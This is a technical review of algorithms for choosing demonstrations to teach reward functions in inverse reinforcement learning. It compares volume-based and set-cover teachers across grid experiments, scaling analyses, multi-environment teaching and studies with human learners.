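Seventeen demonstrations is many more than Cakmak and Lopes needed in their 2012 navigation tasks, where one was enough for Tasks 1 and 2 and two were enough for Tasks 3 and 4. Most of the difference arises because they counted a whole path as one demonstration. In a world with four actions, a path of 17 steps can contain 51 inequalities, as many as 17 separate state-action pairs. The path is less useful if its cells repeat the same constraints, but a teacher who is allowed to show paths can still provide many pairs in one demonstration.

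Their tasks also left less to infer. Only the ratios between weights affect behaviour, so three features leave at most two numbers to infer and eight features leave seven. The 2012 maps were hand-drawn, with large patches of the same ground and one or two places where the agent faces a real choice. One well-placed path through such a place is enough to infer the main trade-off. On a grid with eight features scattered at random, each cell reveals only a few of the trade-offs, and different cells reveal different ones.

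Cakmak and Lopes also didn't check that their demonstrations supplied every needed constraint. So although the 2012 and 2019 demonstration counts are both small, they measure different things and don't conflict.

### A test at equal budgets

In the nine-by-nine comparison, each method used its own stopping rule, so the table mixes the effect of how a method chooses demonstrations with the effect of when it stops. The volume method's eight pairs may be better or worse than the first eight that set cover would choose, and they may be no better than eight random pairs.

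A fair test would give every method the same grids, candidate demonstrations and learner. Each method would show one demonstration, then two, then three, and the experimenter would record the policy loss and the number of wrong actions each time. The random teacher needs many runs per grid because its results vary from run to run. The volume method needs enough samples to keep ranking the candidates after its region has become small. On small grids, the experimenter could also try every set of a given size to measure how far both greedy methods fall short of the best set.

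The corridor with a star at one end and a diamond at the other is small enough to do this by hand. The star is worth 1, the diamond 2, and each grey cell costs 1. Suppose the learner picks its reward at random from the remaining region, and starts equally often in each of the nine cells between the goals. The average policy loss is then:

| Paths shown | Volume method | Set cover | Random start cells |
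|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 or 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

With one path, the volume method does best. Set cover scores the two middle paths equally, so its loss depends on how it breaks the tie. The random teacher hardly improves from one path to two, because paths from seven of the nine starting cells show only that grey cells are not a reward. These results weakly support using the volume method when a teacher can give very few demonstrations. The support is weak because volume is easy to measure exactly in a corridor with three features, whereas the problems on the nine-by-nine grids began with measuring it.

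Later papers have not compared the volume method with set cover using equal numbers of demonstrations. Cakmak and Lopes's learning curves compare the volume method with random starts. In Tasks 1 and 2 of their user study, the budgets were roughly equal because each person had to choose a single demonstration, as the algorithm did. Of the ten people who taught Task 1 without advice, three chose an optimal demonstration, and none of the ten did so in Task 2. These results show how well people choose demonstrations, but the study did not test set cover.

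In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) describe both greedy methods as related work. They compare their own teachers, which observe the learner and adapt, with a teacher that picks demonstrations at random.

In *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021) plot the learner's reward after each step for set cover, a random teacher, and several adaptive teachers in a simulated driving world with 800 states. The set-cover teacher runs out of demonstrations before the experiment ends and then shows random ones. Their own adaptive teacher beat both set cover and random choice in every version of the test. They did not test the volume method. Set cover shows each constraint once because it is designed for a learner that absorbs it immediately, but this learner changes its weights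 only a little after each demonstration, so the curves partly measure that mismatch.

In 2026, Larian and colleagues compared set cover with a random teacher, giving both the same number of queries. Each of their ten runs used 50 environments with different layouts and the same true reward, and they kept ten of the environments for testing. On six-by-six grids, the learner taught by set cover had zero loss in the test environments for every kind of feedback, while the random teacher's learner had a substantially higher loss. The random teacher's demonstrations covered only a small part of the constraint list, but they still worked better than most other random feedback. The nine-by-nine table shows the same gap between coverage and loss.

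The result also favors set cover because the two methods were compared at the budget set cover needs to finish its list, where its choices help most. The result might differ at half that budget, because a half-finished cover has no guarantee on the loss. The volume method is missing from this comparison too.

### Set cover as a yardstick for learners that ask

Brown and Niekum also used set cover to evaluate active learners, which choose their own questions. An active learner doesn't know the reward, so it has to search for the informative states, while a teacher already knows where they are. In the corridor, the teacher needs two paths. A learner might know that the agent always walks to one end or the other, but not where it switches between them. With nine cells there are ten possible switching points, and each answer at best halves them, so the learner may need four questions. The fewest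 demonstrations a teacher can use is therefore a lower bound for any learner that has to be certain.

Finding the best possible teacher is too hard in general, so Brown and Niekum put the greedy set cover in its place. They built 100 random grids of ten by ten cells with ten features, again one per cell. Each question named a starting state, and the learner got back an optimal trajectory of 20 steps from there. After each answer the learner updated its beliefs with the same Bayesian method and settings as before, and Brown and Niekum measured the policy loss of its most probable reward. They compared four ways of choosing the next question:

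- **Random:** any state.
- **Max Entropy**, which Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed in 2009: the state where the learner is least sure which action the teacher would take.
- **Max Infogain**, from Cui and Niekum in 2017: the trajectory that the learner expects to change its beliefs the most.
- **Max VaR**, from Brown, Cui and Niekum in 2018: the state where the learner's best guess could cost it the most. The cost is the 95th percentile of the policy loss over all rewards the learner still considers possible, which finance calls a value at risk.

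Max Entropy and Max VaR can select different states for the next demonstration. Suppose that in one state the learner gives two actions an equal chance of being best, but their returns differ by only 0.01. In another state it is 90% sure of an action but loses 5 if it is wrong. The entropy is 1 bit in the first state and 0.47 bits in the second, so Max Entropy selects the first, where a wrong choice loses only 0.01. Max VaR selects the second, because the 10% chance of losing 5 covers the worst 5% of cases.

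In the experiment, all the active strategies did about equally well for the first few questions. Later, Max Entropy did no better than random, which agrees with what Lopes and colleagues had found in complex tasks. Max Infogain and Max VaR did better. Max VaR came closest to the set-cover benchmark, and Brown and Niekum call its questions "a good approximation of maximally informative queries" but give no number for the remaining gap. The test also suits Max VaR, which chooses questions by policy loss, the same measure the graph plots.

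The paper calls the benchmark a "lower bound" on the number of questions, but the graph's caption calls it "approximately optimal". The caption's wording is safer because a greedy cover can be larger than necessary, and a learner can then need fewer demonstrations. In the example of rooms A, B and C, the greedy teacher shows all three, although A and B are enough. A learner that asks about the rooms in random order has a one in three chance of asking about A and B in its first two questions, in which case it knows everything after one demonstration fewer than the supposed lower bound.

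The logarithmic guarantee gives a valid but loose lower bound on the number of demonstrations needed, because with 20-step trajectories it allows the greedy cover to be up to 4.7 times the size of the smallest. If greedy set cover selects nine trajectories on some grid, a learner that needs certainty may need only two.

The learners in the experiment acted on their most probable reward after every question, even before they were certain. Set cover picks the trajectory that supplies the most missing constraints, which may not be the one that lowers the loss most at that point. Its loss can therefore be higher than the best achievable loss at any number of questions until the cover is complete.

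A strategy that nearly matches the benchmark does about as well as a good teacher, but both may use more demonstrations than necessary. Brown and Niekum could probably have settled part of this question on grids of this size. With a hundred candidate trajectories, standard integer programming software can usually find the smallest cover, which would be a lower bound for any learner that requires certainty, at least when no actions tie.

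## Growth in features, states and environments

The volume method stopped too early even on the nine-by-nine grids, which have only eight features, because of how it measures the remaining region. This problem gets worse much faster than the number of features grows.

### How the samples run out

Suppose there are k kinds of object, each with its own weight, and an agent always takes the better of two objects. The first room offers the best and second-best kinds, the next room the second-best and third-best, and so on. The agent's choices in these k − 1 rooms determine the whole ranking, so the equivalence class contains every weight vector with that ranking. There are k! rankings, and each fills an equal part of the hypercube, so the class fills 1/k! of it.

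| Features | Share of the hypercube | Samples in the class, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/24 | 41,667 |
| 6 | 1/720 | 1,389 |
| 8 | 1/40,320 | 25 |
| 10 | 1/3,628,800 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 1/479,001,600 | 0.002 |

With 25 samples in the class, the typical error in its estimated share is a fifth of that share. With ten features, about three in four sets of a million samples contain no vector from the class. Once the remaining region contains no samples, no candidate demonstration can improve the estimate, and teaching ends.

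The greedy loop reaches that point after a fixed number of rooms, however many kinds of object there are. The first room leaves half of the hypercube. A second room leaves a sixth if it shares an object with the first and a quarter if it doesn't, so the teacher extends the ranking by one kind at a time. After m rooms, 1/(m + 1)! of the hypercube remains. Out of a million samples, about 2.8 remain after eight rooms and 0.28 after nine, so the method stops after about nine rooms. Nine rooms are a complete lesson for ten kinds of object, but for fifty kinds they leave out forty of the 49 rooms that set cover would show.

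Drawing more samples raises this limit only slightly. The method stops after about seven rooms with 10⁴ samples, and each tenfold increase adds about one more, reaching ten with 10⁷. In the nine-by-nine table, the first tenfold increase adds 1.3 state-action pairs, the second 1.5 and the third 1.8, so each additional pair cuts the region by a factor of roughly four to six. At 1.8 pairs per tenfold increase, the volume method would need about 7 × 10¹¹ samples to show as many pairs as set cover does. If the run time grew in proportion, one grid would take more than twenty years. This extrapolation is crude, and a complete cover may need fewer pairs than the greedy one has, but it suggests that drawing more samples won't be enough.

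Rankings are also fairly large classes. A narrower class arises when every kind of ground has a penalty and the teacher's behaviour shows that each is at least twice as bad as the next. This class fills 1/24,576 of the hypercube with four features and about 1/3,900,000 with five, so a million samples would yield on average about 41 hits with four features and 0.25 with five. Cakmak and Lopes used three features in all their tasks, too few for this problem to appear.

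### A test that varies the number of features

Brown and Niekum tested the effect by varying the number of features on six-by-six grids. They used a deterministic teacher to rule out ties between actions as the reason the volume method stopped. Demonstrations were six steps long, the volume method drew a million samples, and the results are averages over 30 runs.

The set-cover method chose more demonstrations as the number of features rose. The volume method's sets levelled off and then shrank slightly, although it needed nearly a thousand times as much computing time. Brown and Niekum conclude that the volume method consistently underestimates the number of demonstrations needed with ten or more features. The ranking example also runs out of samples at ten features, but that is partly a coincidence, since a random grid rarely produces a pure ranking.

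One likely reason for the slight fall is that more features make the first demonstrations more informative. When an agent picks the best of four objects, its choice leaves a third of the hypercube if two of the others are of the same kind, but a quarter if all four are different. On a grid with many features, neighbouring cells repeat each other less, so each path removes more of the hypercube and the samples run out sooner.

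Brown and Niekum report the size of the sets in this test but not how well a learner did with them. Part of the gap in size could in principle come from the greedy cover being larger than necessary, because with six-step paths and four actions it can be up to 3.5 times as large as the smallest cover. This is unlikely, since on the nine-by-nine grids the volume method's small sets left the learner with wrong actions in 19% to 44% of the cells.

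### Whether a better volume estimate would help

Brown and Niekum point out that computing the volume exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Approximating the volume is easier. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan proved in 1991 that a randomised algorithm can do it for any convex region in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. Their algorithm builds a chain of regions from a simple shape to the target, each filling a sizeable part of the one before. It then estimates the ratio of each region's volume to the previous one's and multiplies these ratios.

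The volume method already produces such a chain, because the region after each demonstration lies inside the previous one. To choose the next demonstration, the teacher needs only the share of the current region that each candidate would leave, so it can draw fresh samples inside the current region after every pick. Hit-and-run sampling does this by starting from a point in the region, choosing a random direction, finding where the line in that direction leaves the region, and moving to a random point on the segment inside the region.

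In the ranking with ten kinds of object, the first room leaves 1/2 of the region, the second leaves 1/3 of what is left, and so on until the ninth leaves 1/10. If each round drew 1,000 fresh points from the current region, about 100 would remain after the last round. The whole lesson would take 9,000 points, whereas a million points drawn uniformly from the original region would leave an average of 0.28.

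Sampling the points takes a lot of computation, though. Successive points lie close together, so the sampler has to take many steps between the ones it keeps, especially when the region is long and thin, and each step has to check the line against every constraint in force. Ties would still flatten the region. A thousand points would also often miss a demonstration that removes less than a thousandth of the region, so the teacher could still stop too early. A linear program avoids this last problem by deciding exactly whether the constraints already shown imply those of a candidate. The teacher would then sample only to rank the candidates and use linear programs to decide when to stop.

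With these repairs the volume method would probably reach a full cover in ten or more dimensions. Neither Brown and Niekum nor Larian and colleagues tested this, so nobody knows whether it would choose better demonstration sets than set cover does at the same size. Larian and colleagues measure volume by checking a dense grid of points on a disc, which works because they do it only for two features. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10⁴ points in two dimensions and 10¹⁶ in eight. In their larger experiments they replace volume with the share of constraints covered.

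### Counting operations as the states multiply

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, k the number of features and N the number of samples. Moves never fail, each state has one best action, the teacher can start in any state, and each demonstration is a single step. A sweep updates the values of all the states once. At γ = 0.95, 135 sweeps reduce the starting error by a factor of a thousand.

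| Step | Method | Rough count | Nine-by-nine grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the optimal policy | both | sweeps × S × A | 44,000 |
| Compute feature expectations | both | sweeps × S × k | 87,000 |
| Write out the constraints | both | S × (A − 1) × k | 1,944 |
| Test the samples, first round | volume | N × S × (A − 1) × k | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ for N = 10⁷ |
| Remove redundant constraints | set cover | up to S × (A − 1) linear programs | at most 243 programs |
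| Pick demonstrations | set cover | picks × candidates × constraints in each | 4,100 |

Testing the samples takes most of the computation in the volume method. The first round takes the longest because later rounds test only the remaining samples. For longer demonstrations, the teacher can test each sample once against the constraints of every state and then look up the results for each path.

The counts don't explain the whole difference in run time. At 10⁷ samples the volume method took about a millisecond per sample, but a modern processor can do 2,000 multiplications in a few microseconds. Going from 10⁴ to 10⁵ samples little more than doubled the time, so roughly 200 seconds of each run didn't depend on the number of samples. Computing the policy and feature expectations can't account for those 200 seconds, because set cover computes the same ones in under a second. A better implementation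 would probably narrow the gap considerably, but judging by the table, it would still be large.

For set cover, the linear programs that remove redundant constraints are in theory the slowest step, but they save more time than they take. Brown and Niekum's teacher took 1.0 seconds with them and 12.4 seconds without them. Without them, the greedy loop ran for about 67 rounds instead of 17 and compared the candidates with a much longer list of constraints each time. Recording once which candidate covers which constraint could also save much of this time, but the teacher would still choose about fifty extra demonstrations.

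Almost every count in the table grows in proportion to the number of states. The work in the linear programs grows faster, because both their number and their size increase. A 100-by-100 grid has up to 30,000 constraints, 123 times as many as the nine-by-nine grid, so testing each against all the others takes about 15,000 times as much work. If the linear programs take up most of the 1.0 seconds, the larger grid would need about four hours. Clarkson's 1994 algorithm reduces this work by testing each constraint only against those already known to be needed. The work then grows with the total number of constraints times the number needed, and the number needed is small on grids with few features.

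The matrix formula for the feature expectations also becomes slow at that size. Solving 10,000 equations directly takes about 3 × 10¹¹ multiplications, while 135 sweeps of the recursion take about 10⁷, since each state on a grid leads to only a few others.

More states also hurt the volume method by narrowing the equivalence class. Suppose the penalty for crossing a dark cell is 2.65 times that for a light one, and at each junction the agent chooses between a path of p dark cells and one of q light cells. Without discounting, its choice shows whether the ratio of the penalties is above or below q/p. A larger map has longer paths, which give more values of q/p and so can bound the ratio more tightly.

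| Longest path on offer | Ratios that fit all the choices | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 2 to 3 | 2.1% |
| 10 cells | 2.50 to 2.67 | 0.31% |
| 30 cells | 2.64 to 2.67 | 0.054% |

Two constraints are enough in every row, one for each end of the range, so set cover has no more constraints to cover on the largest map than on the smallest. A million samples are still plenty for the volume method here, because there is only one ratio. With eight features there would be seven ratios, and if going from three cells to ten narrowed the range of each as much as it does here, the class would shrink by a factor of nearly 600,000.

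Nobody has checked this by experiment. Brown and Niekum used six by six, nine by nine and ten by ten grids, but for different purposes and with different features and demonstration lengths, so their results don't show the effect of size. Cakmak and Lopes used two hand-drawn maps and reported no run times. Larian and colleagues kept their grid size fixed.

### Continuous state spaces

The possible positions of a robot arm cannot all be listed, so Brown and Niekum propose building both the constraints and the candidate demonstrations from optimal trajectories that start in a representative sample of states. The feature expectations can come from a learned model of successor features, which needs neither a list of states nor known dynamics. Brown and Niekum leave all this to future work, and in 2026 Larian and colleagues still name continuous domains as an open direction for their own method.

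The loop always ends, but it is less clear what the learner gets from the finished list, for three reasons that Brown and Niekum don't discuss.

A random sample of starting positions can miss important states. If a decisive junction lies on the path from only 1% of starting positions, 100 random starts have a 37% chance of missing it. The greedy algorithm then terminates normally, without any warning that a constraint is missing.

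Errors in the feature expectations are most harmful where the demonstrations are most informative. An informative action is only slightly better than its alternative, so its constraint plane passes close to the true weights. If the weights are −1 and −4 and the action's return is higher by 0.01, an error of 0.003 in the expected amount of the second feature changes the return by 0.012, which can reverse the inequality and exclude the true reward.

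The list of constraints may also have no natural end. With two features, the class is a wedge with two edges, however many states the teacher samples. With three, a cross-section of the class is a polygon, and sampling more states can keep adding short sides until the boundary is nearly a curve. The teacher would then need a threshold for which sides are too short to cover, which set cover was meant to avoid. A limit on policy loss would be the natural choice, but the count of uncovered constraints doesn't measure loss.

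### Teaching in more than one environment

The most extensive development of the set-cover method is by Larian and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026). Their learner has to act well in environments it has never seen. All the environments share features and reward weights, but they differ in layout, goal location, or how actions move the agent. The teacher knows the reward and every training environment, but not the test environments.

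The teacher can use demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Larian and colleagues put them on a common footing by treating each as a choice between trajectories. A person picks an option with a probability proportional to e^(β × return), where β measures how reliable the person is. As β grows without limit, the person always picks the better option, and each piece of feedback reduces to one or more inequalities:

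w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0

Here ξ⁺ is the trajectory that the person prefers, ξ⁻ is the other one, and Φ is the discounted sum of features along a trajectory. The generalised behavioural equivalence class of a set of feedback D is the set of weight vectors that satisfy every such inequality from D. D can include feedback from several environments because they all share the same weights. If D consists of optimal demonstrations from one environment that together visit every state, the generalised class equals the ordinary one.

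The constraint implied by an emergency stop depends on how long the robot is assumed to stand still afterward. Suppose a person stops a robot in the top right of the six-cell grid as it is about to go left through the grey cell. In the main text, the robot stands still for as long as the interrupted trajectory would have lasted, so the stop implies that a white cell is at least as good as a grey one, w0 ≥ w1. In the appendix, it stands still forever, which gives 9.1·w0 ≥ w1. A person with the weights −1 and −4 would press the button under the first assumption but not the second, because standing still forever has a return of −10, while letting the robot continue has a return of −5.41.

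Larian and colleagues prove that each emergency stop can only involve features that appear on the interrupted trajectory. Stopping a robot on a path of white and grey cells therefore teaches it nothing about lava.

### Comparisons against demonstrations

According to three propositions, unlimited comparisons in one environment leave a strictly smaller region than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. The first half of the argument is that each of the other kinds of feedback compares two trajectories under some restriction, such as the same starting state, so a person who can compare any two trajectories can supply all the same constraints and more.

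The comparison region is *strictly* smaller because of an assumption in the appendix. For each of the other kinds of feedback, the appendix assumes that some true ordering of two trajectories rules out a part of that feedback's region with positive volume, which is very nearly the conclusion itself. The assumption also has to exclude ties, because the comparison region is defined using only pairs in which one trajectory is truly better. If a star and a diamond are worth the same, demonstrations of both force their weights to be equal, but these comparisons don't. The printed regions for corrections and emergency stops also omit a condition the propositions need, that the person really prefers the corrected or halted trajectory.

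In a room with ten kinds of object, of which the star is the best, one demonstration leaves 10% of the hypercube. Comparing the star with each of the other nine objects also leaves 10%. Nine comparisons between neighbours in the ranking leave 0.00003%, because they also rank the other nine objects. That ranking doesn't affect what the agent does in this room, but it determines what the agent does in a room without the star. The advantage of comparisons therefore matters mainly to a teacher who cares about other environments.

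Demonstrations did best in the test with a limited budget, leaving the smallest region at every budget up to 20. In discussing the test's heatmaps, Larian and colleagues mention a crossover at which comparisons "overtake" demonstrations, but there is no crossover in the volumes they measured, which were averaged over a hundred draws of feedback per budget.

This test used random queries, which favours demonstrations. With two features the region is a wedge, and two comparisons, one for each edge, would shrink it as far as any number of comparisons can. A teacher who chooses well would need two queries, compared with more than fifteen chosen at random. The test supports the claim that a random demonstration contains more information than a random comparison, but provides little evidence about a teacher who picks the best of each.

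### Why one environment may not be enough

Larian and colleagues' main theorem compares two environments by the differences in feature totals between pairs of trajectories. If the second environment has a difference that is not a linear combination of those in the first, then some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but fails in the second.

The proof builds this reward using a direction u that is perpendicular to every difference in the first environment but not to every difference in the second. Adding any multiple of u to the true weights changes no comparison in the first environment, but a large enough multiple reverses a comparison in the second. For example, if the first environment has no lava, u can be the weight of lava. The learner could then assign lava a high reward, and no feedback from the first environment would contradict it.

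The theorem is correct, but it covers only features or combinations of features that the first environment can't vary at all. The paper's illustration, two grids with white and grey cells, is probably not such a case. On a grid like the six-cell one, an agent can take more white steps without taking more grey ones, or more grey steps without taking more white ones, so the differences already point in every direction of the plane. The two grids differ in how tightly the inequalities bound the ratio.

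Demonstrations on the six-cell grid show only that grey is at least 2.539 times as bad as white, so a learner could infer that it is ten times as bad. Suppose that in another grid, without discounting, the agent must cross either one grey cell or six white ones. With true weights of −1 for white and −4 for grey, it should cross the grey cell, for a reward of −4. The learner would cross the white cells instead and get −6. One demonstration in the second grid would correct this error by showing that grey is at most six times as bad as white. The theorem doesn't apply to this pair of grids, although the second one clearly adds information.

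### The two-stage cover

Larian and colleagues call their algorithm Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT). It minimises the number of environments first and the number of queries second. The steps are:

1. In every training environment, list the constraints that each candidate piece of feedback would produce, and merge these lists, dropping duplicates.
2. Pick the environment that offers the most constraints not yet covered. Repeat until the chosen environments offer the whole merged list.
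3. Start again with an empty cover. Among the candidates in the chosen environments, pick the one that covers the most missing constraints, and repeat until nothing is missing.

Suppose environment A provides constraints 1 to 4, B provides 3 to 5, and C provides 5 and 6. The first stage picks A, which adds four constraints, then C, which adds the other two, and leaves out B. Suppose also that A has a demonstration that covers 1, 2 and 3 and a comparison that covers 4, and that C has a demonstration that covers 5 and 6. The second stage picks the demonstration in A, then the one in C, then the comparison, so the teacher covers all six constraints with three queries in two environments.

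Larian and colleagues argue that the average policy loss over the training environments is a proxy for the loss in unseen environments when both sets come from the same distribution, as training and test data do in ordinary machine learning.

### The experiments

The first domain, GridWorld, is the set of six-by-six grids on which the set-cover learner had zero loss in the test layouts. The second, LavaMiniGrid, has layouts with lava and a goal. Its four features are the distance to the goal, standing on lava, standing next to lava, and a penalty per step, with weights of −1, −8, −2 and −0.05. In both domains, the teacher used 40 of the 50 environments in each run. Each run regenerated everything from the layouts to the feedback. The learner used Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method, which looks for a reward that favours the preferred behaviour by as wide a margin as possible, so the reward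 it chooses tends to lie away from the edge of the region.

In LavaMiniGrid, as on the grids, the random teacher did worse than HSCOT for every kind of feedback. HSCOT's learner had almost no loss in the unseen layouts. Mixing demonstrations with one other kind of feedback gave losses close to zero in both domains. Under the random teacher, emergency stops beat comparisons in LavaMiniGrid. People press the stop button just before the robot enters the lava, the mistake that matters most there, while two random trajectories seldom differ in how much lava they touch.

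The number of environments in which each teacher asked for feedback, out of the 40 available, averaged over the ten runs:

| Feedback | GridWorld, HSCOT | GridWorld, random | LavaMiniGrid, HSCOT | LavaMiniGrid, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

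The differences are small because the random teacher makes few queries and seldom returns to an environment. A teacher who draws B queries at random from M environments visits about M·(1 − (1 − 1/M)^B) of them. With M = 40, the random column's average of 5.2 environments corresponds to five or six queries, and 15.0 to about 18. HSCOT therefore can't visit many fewer environments by concentrating its queries, and its advantage comes from which environments it picks.

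Complete coverage with such small budgets is plausible only if the merged list of constraints was much shorter than its definition implies. Forty grids with 36 cells and three rejected actions per cell produce up to 4,320 constraints, and random layouts should rarely produce identical ones. Five or six paths on a six-by-six grid contain a few hundred at most. Perhaps the code drops redundant constraints, as Brown and Niekum's does, or the teacher had few candidates to choose from. The description of the algorithm mentions only removing duplicates.

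Coverage doesn't mean the same thing for every kind of feedback. Larian and colleagues define the full list over all four kinds, and report that HSCOT covers all of it in every setting, including those with emergency stops alone. But by their own propositions, emergency stops can't supply everything that comparisons can, so the coverage percentages must refer to a separate list for each kind. In one set of 50 lava layouts, the average loss was 0.000 with comparisons, corrections or demonstrations, and 0.188 with emergency stops. A teacher limited to emergency stops can therefore cover everything on its list and still leave the learner making mistakes.

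A simple argument, which isn't in the paper, explains the low losses in unseen environments. If 41 environments are drawn at random, with 40 used for teaching and the last for testing, the test environment can add a new constraint only if every cover of all 41 includes it. If about 4.3 environments are enough to cover everything, at most about 4.3 of the 41 can be indispensable. Since the order of drawing is arbitrary, the probability that the last one is indispensable is at most 4.3/41, or about 10%. So in at least about nine out of ten test grids, the teacher's policy is optimal under every reward that still fits the demonstrations. The same calculation for LavaMiniGrid gives 13%. The argument assumes that the candidate demonstrations visit every state and that the test environments resemble the training ones, so it may fail if the test environments have larger maps or new features.

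Adding training environments makes this bound stronger as long as the number needed for a cover grows more slowly than the total. Whether it does is unknown, because every run used 50 environments. The amount of computation is easier to predict. The teacher has to solve each environment once, so that part grows in proportion to the number of environments. Testing a merged list of 4,320 constraints for redundancy is harder, but the teacher can first test each environment's 108 constraints separately, because a constraint that is redundant in one environment stays redundant when others are added. Comparisons are harder to scale because the number of pairs rises with the square of the trajectory pool. A pool of 100 trajectories per environment forms 4,950 pairs, which makes 198,000 candidates over 40 environments.

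## Learners who do not reason as the methods assume

Both greedy methods choose demonstrations for a half-space learner. Brown and Niekum prove that three existing kinds of learner are half-space learners when the demonstrations contain no errors, and they claim their guarantee only for those three. People reason differently, as do learners that know a teacher picked their examples and learners that adjust their weights slightly after each example.

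### Error-free demonstrations

The proof starts with the Bayesian learner from the nine-by-nine grids, which uses the formula e^(α·Q(s, a)). As α grows, the probability of any action that is worse than an alternative goes to zero. If a set of demonstrations includes one such action, the probability of the whole set also goes to zero, so the only rewards left are those under which every demonstrated action is at least as good as its alternatives. Maximum-likelihood learners use the same formula. Melo, Lopes and Ferreira showed in 2010 that policy matching, the gradient method that trained the learner in the 2012 navigation tasks, accepts the same rewards as the Bayesian method.

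The proof has a gap when demonstrations are single steps. The learner computes Q as if the agent will then act optimally under whichever reward the learner is considering, but the set-cover method computes its constraints as if the agent will then follow the teacher's policy. As a result, the single step "top right, down" on the six-cell grid covers the whole list but doesn't stop a Bayesian learner from believing that white cells have a positive reward.

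The gap closes if moves never fail and each demonstration runs to a terminal state. If every action on such a path is optimal under some reward, the path gives the best available return from each of its states. That return is at least as high as the best return after any alternative action, which is at least as high as the return from taking the alternative and then following the teacher's policy. The reward therefore satisfies every constraint that the set-cover method counts. The gap seems to matter little when the teacher shows many single steps, since the learner on the nine-by-nine grids still chose almost every action correctly.

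Real demonstrators make mistakes, so in practice α is finite, which changes how much a learner can infer from a demonstration. In the six-cell grid, the true weights are −1 and −4. Under the rival weights −1 and −2, the agent in the top right cell should go left through the grey cell. A learner with α = 1 gives "top right, down" a probability of 42% under the true weights and 23% under the rival weights. One demonstration of this step therefore favours the true weights by only 1.8 to 1, whereas a half-space learner who knows the rest of the teacher's route would reject the rival weights immediately. Five demonstrations of the same step raise the odds to about 20 to 1.

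Both greedy methods give no value to repeated demonstrations, but a learner who assumes the demonstrator is unreliable needs them. The volume method also looks for decisions in which the teacher's action is only slightly better than the alternative. This learner gains little from those decisions, because an unreliable demonstrator would often get them wrong.

### People as learners

Set-cover demonstrations have also failed to help people. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recruited 162 participants for two online studies with three grid games. In the delivery game, an agent delivers a package and is penalized for crossing mud. In the two-goal game, it can finish at either goal, and the goals have different rewards. In the skateboard game, the penalty for each step is smaller once the agent has picked up a skateboard. The studies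 showed the mud and the skateboard as abstract shapes so that participants could not guess how they affected the reward.

Participants knew which features affected the reward but not the weights. They watched the agent behave optimally on a few maps, then drew the path it would take on six new ones. An answer counted as correct only if it earned the highest possible reward. Lee and his co-authors graded the difficulty of each test map by the size of the region of reward weights that would produce the right path. If many sets of weights lead to the same path, a person can predict it without knowing the exact weights. Across both studies, participants got 89% of the easy tests right, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones.

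The first study, with 54 participants, compared demonstrations chosen by set cover with ones that leave a medium-sized or a large region. Every group saw two demonstrations in the delivery and skateboard games and three in the two-goal game.

| Demonstrations | Region left | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Set cover | smallest | 61% |
| Medium information | medium | 65% |
| Low information | large | 67% |

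The differences were not significant (p = 0.30), and with 18 people per group a six-point gap could easily be chance, so the result doesn't establish that set cover is worse for people. But a half-space learner would have done clearly better with the set-cover demonstrations, and the participants showed no sign of that. They also tended to rate demonstrations that contained more information as less informative, a weak but significant correlation (−0.28, p = 0.04).

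Lee and his co-authors offer several explanations. Two or three demonstrations were probably too few, since people can benefit from examples that repeat a point, which set cover omits by design. Participants may also have struggled to take in several constraints at once. Finally, the size of the region depends on alternatives that differ from the agent's path by one action, and these are not always the alternatives a person has in mind.

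Some participants didn't infer a reward. One described "memorizing the patterns of each level/stage" and matching the moves. Two coders sorted the written comments and agreed on 79% of them. Both found more comments that described weighing rewards than comments that described copying or were unclear. Copying was more common in the first study, where people saw fewer demonstrations. The tutorials may have encouraged participants to talk about rewards, because they described the score to everyone as a weighted sum of features.

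In the second study, 108 people saw five demonstrations per game. One group went from easy to hard, one from hard to easy, and one saw only highly informative examples. Overall the three groups did about equally well (p = 0.98). On the hard tests, the group that saw only highly informative examples got 46% right, against 34% for the easy-to-hard group. This could mean that informative demonstrations do help people who see enough of them, or that people copied the examples, since the hard tests look most like the informative ones.

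Clearer presentation helped participants on hard tests. Half of them saw uncluttered maps that changed as little as possible from one demonstration to the next, and half saw the reverse. The first group got 45% of the hard tests right and the second group got 31% (p < 0.001). Neither greedy method accounts for how a demonstration looks.

### Showing people what they don't expect

The next attempt, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022), replaced the one-action alternatives. Its example is a delivery robot for which mud costs three times as much as a step. The robot first takes a detour of two extra steps around some mud, and the person learns that mud is bad but not how bad. On the next map the detour takes four extra steps. The person may expect the robot to go around again, but it goes straight through, which puts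 an upper limit on the cost of mud. The method based on one-action changes leaves out the full detour that the person expected.

In the new method the teacher keeps a model of which rewards the person still thinks possible. It draws a sample of these rewards and works out, for each one, the path that someone who believed it would expect. Each expected path gives one inequality:

w·(μ(robot's policy) − μ(expected policy)) ≥ 0

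Both feature expectations start from the first state of the demonstration. The teacher shows the demonstration that shrinks the region by the largest factor, then updates the model and draws a new sample. (As printed, the loop ends when this factor reaches 0, but a demonstration that changes nothing has a factor of 1.)

On the six-cell grid, a person who thinks all cells cost the same expects the agent in the top right to move left twice. The demonstrated detour contradicts this and gives the constraint 2.539·w0 ≥ w1, which alone leaves half of the square. The set-cover method also counts w0 ≤ 0 as conveyed by the path. That constraint comes from comparing the path with alternatives such as walking into a wall, which few people would consider. Lee and his co-authors assume that people already know each action has a cost. Under that assumption, the person is left with the same 4.9% of the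 square as a half-space learner.

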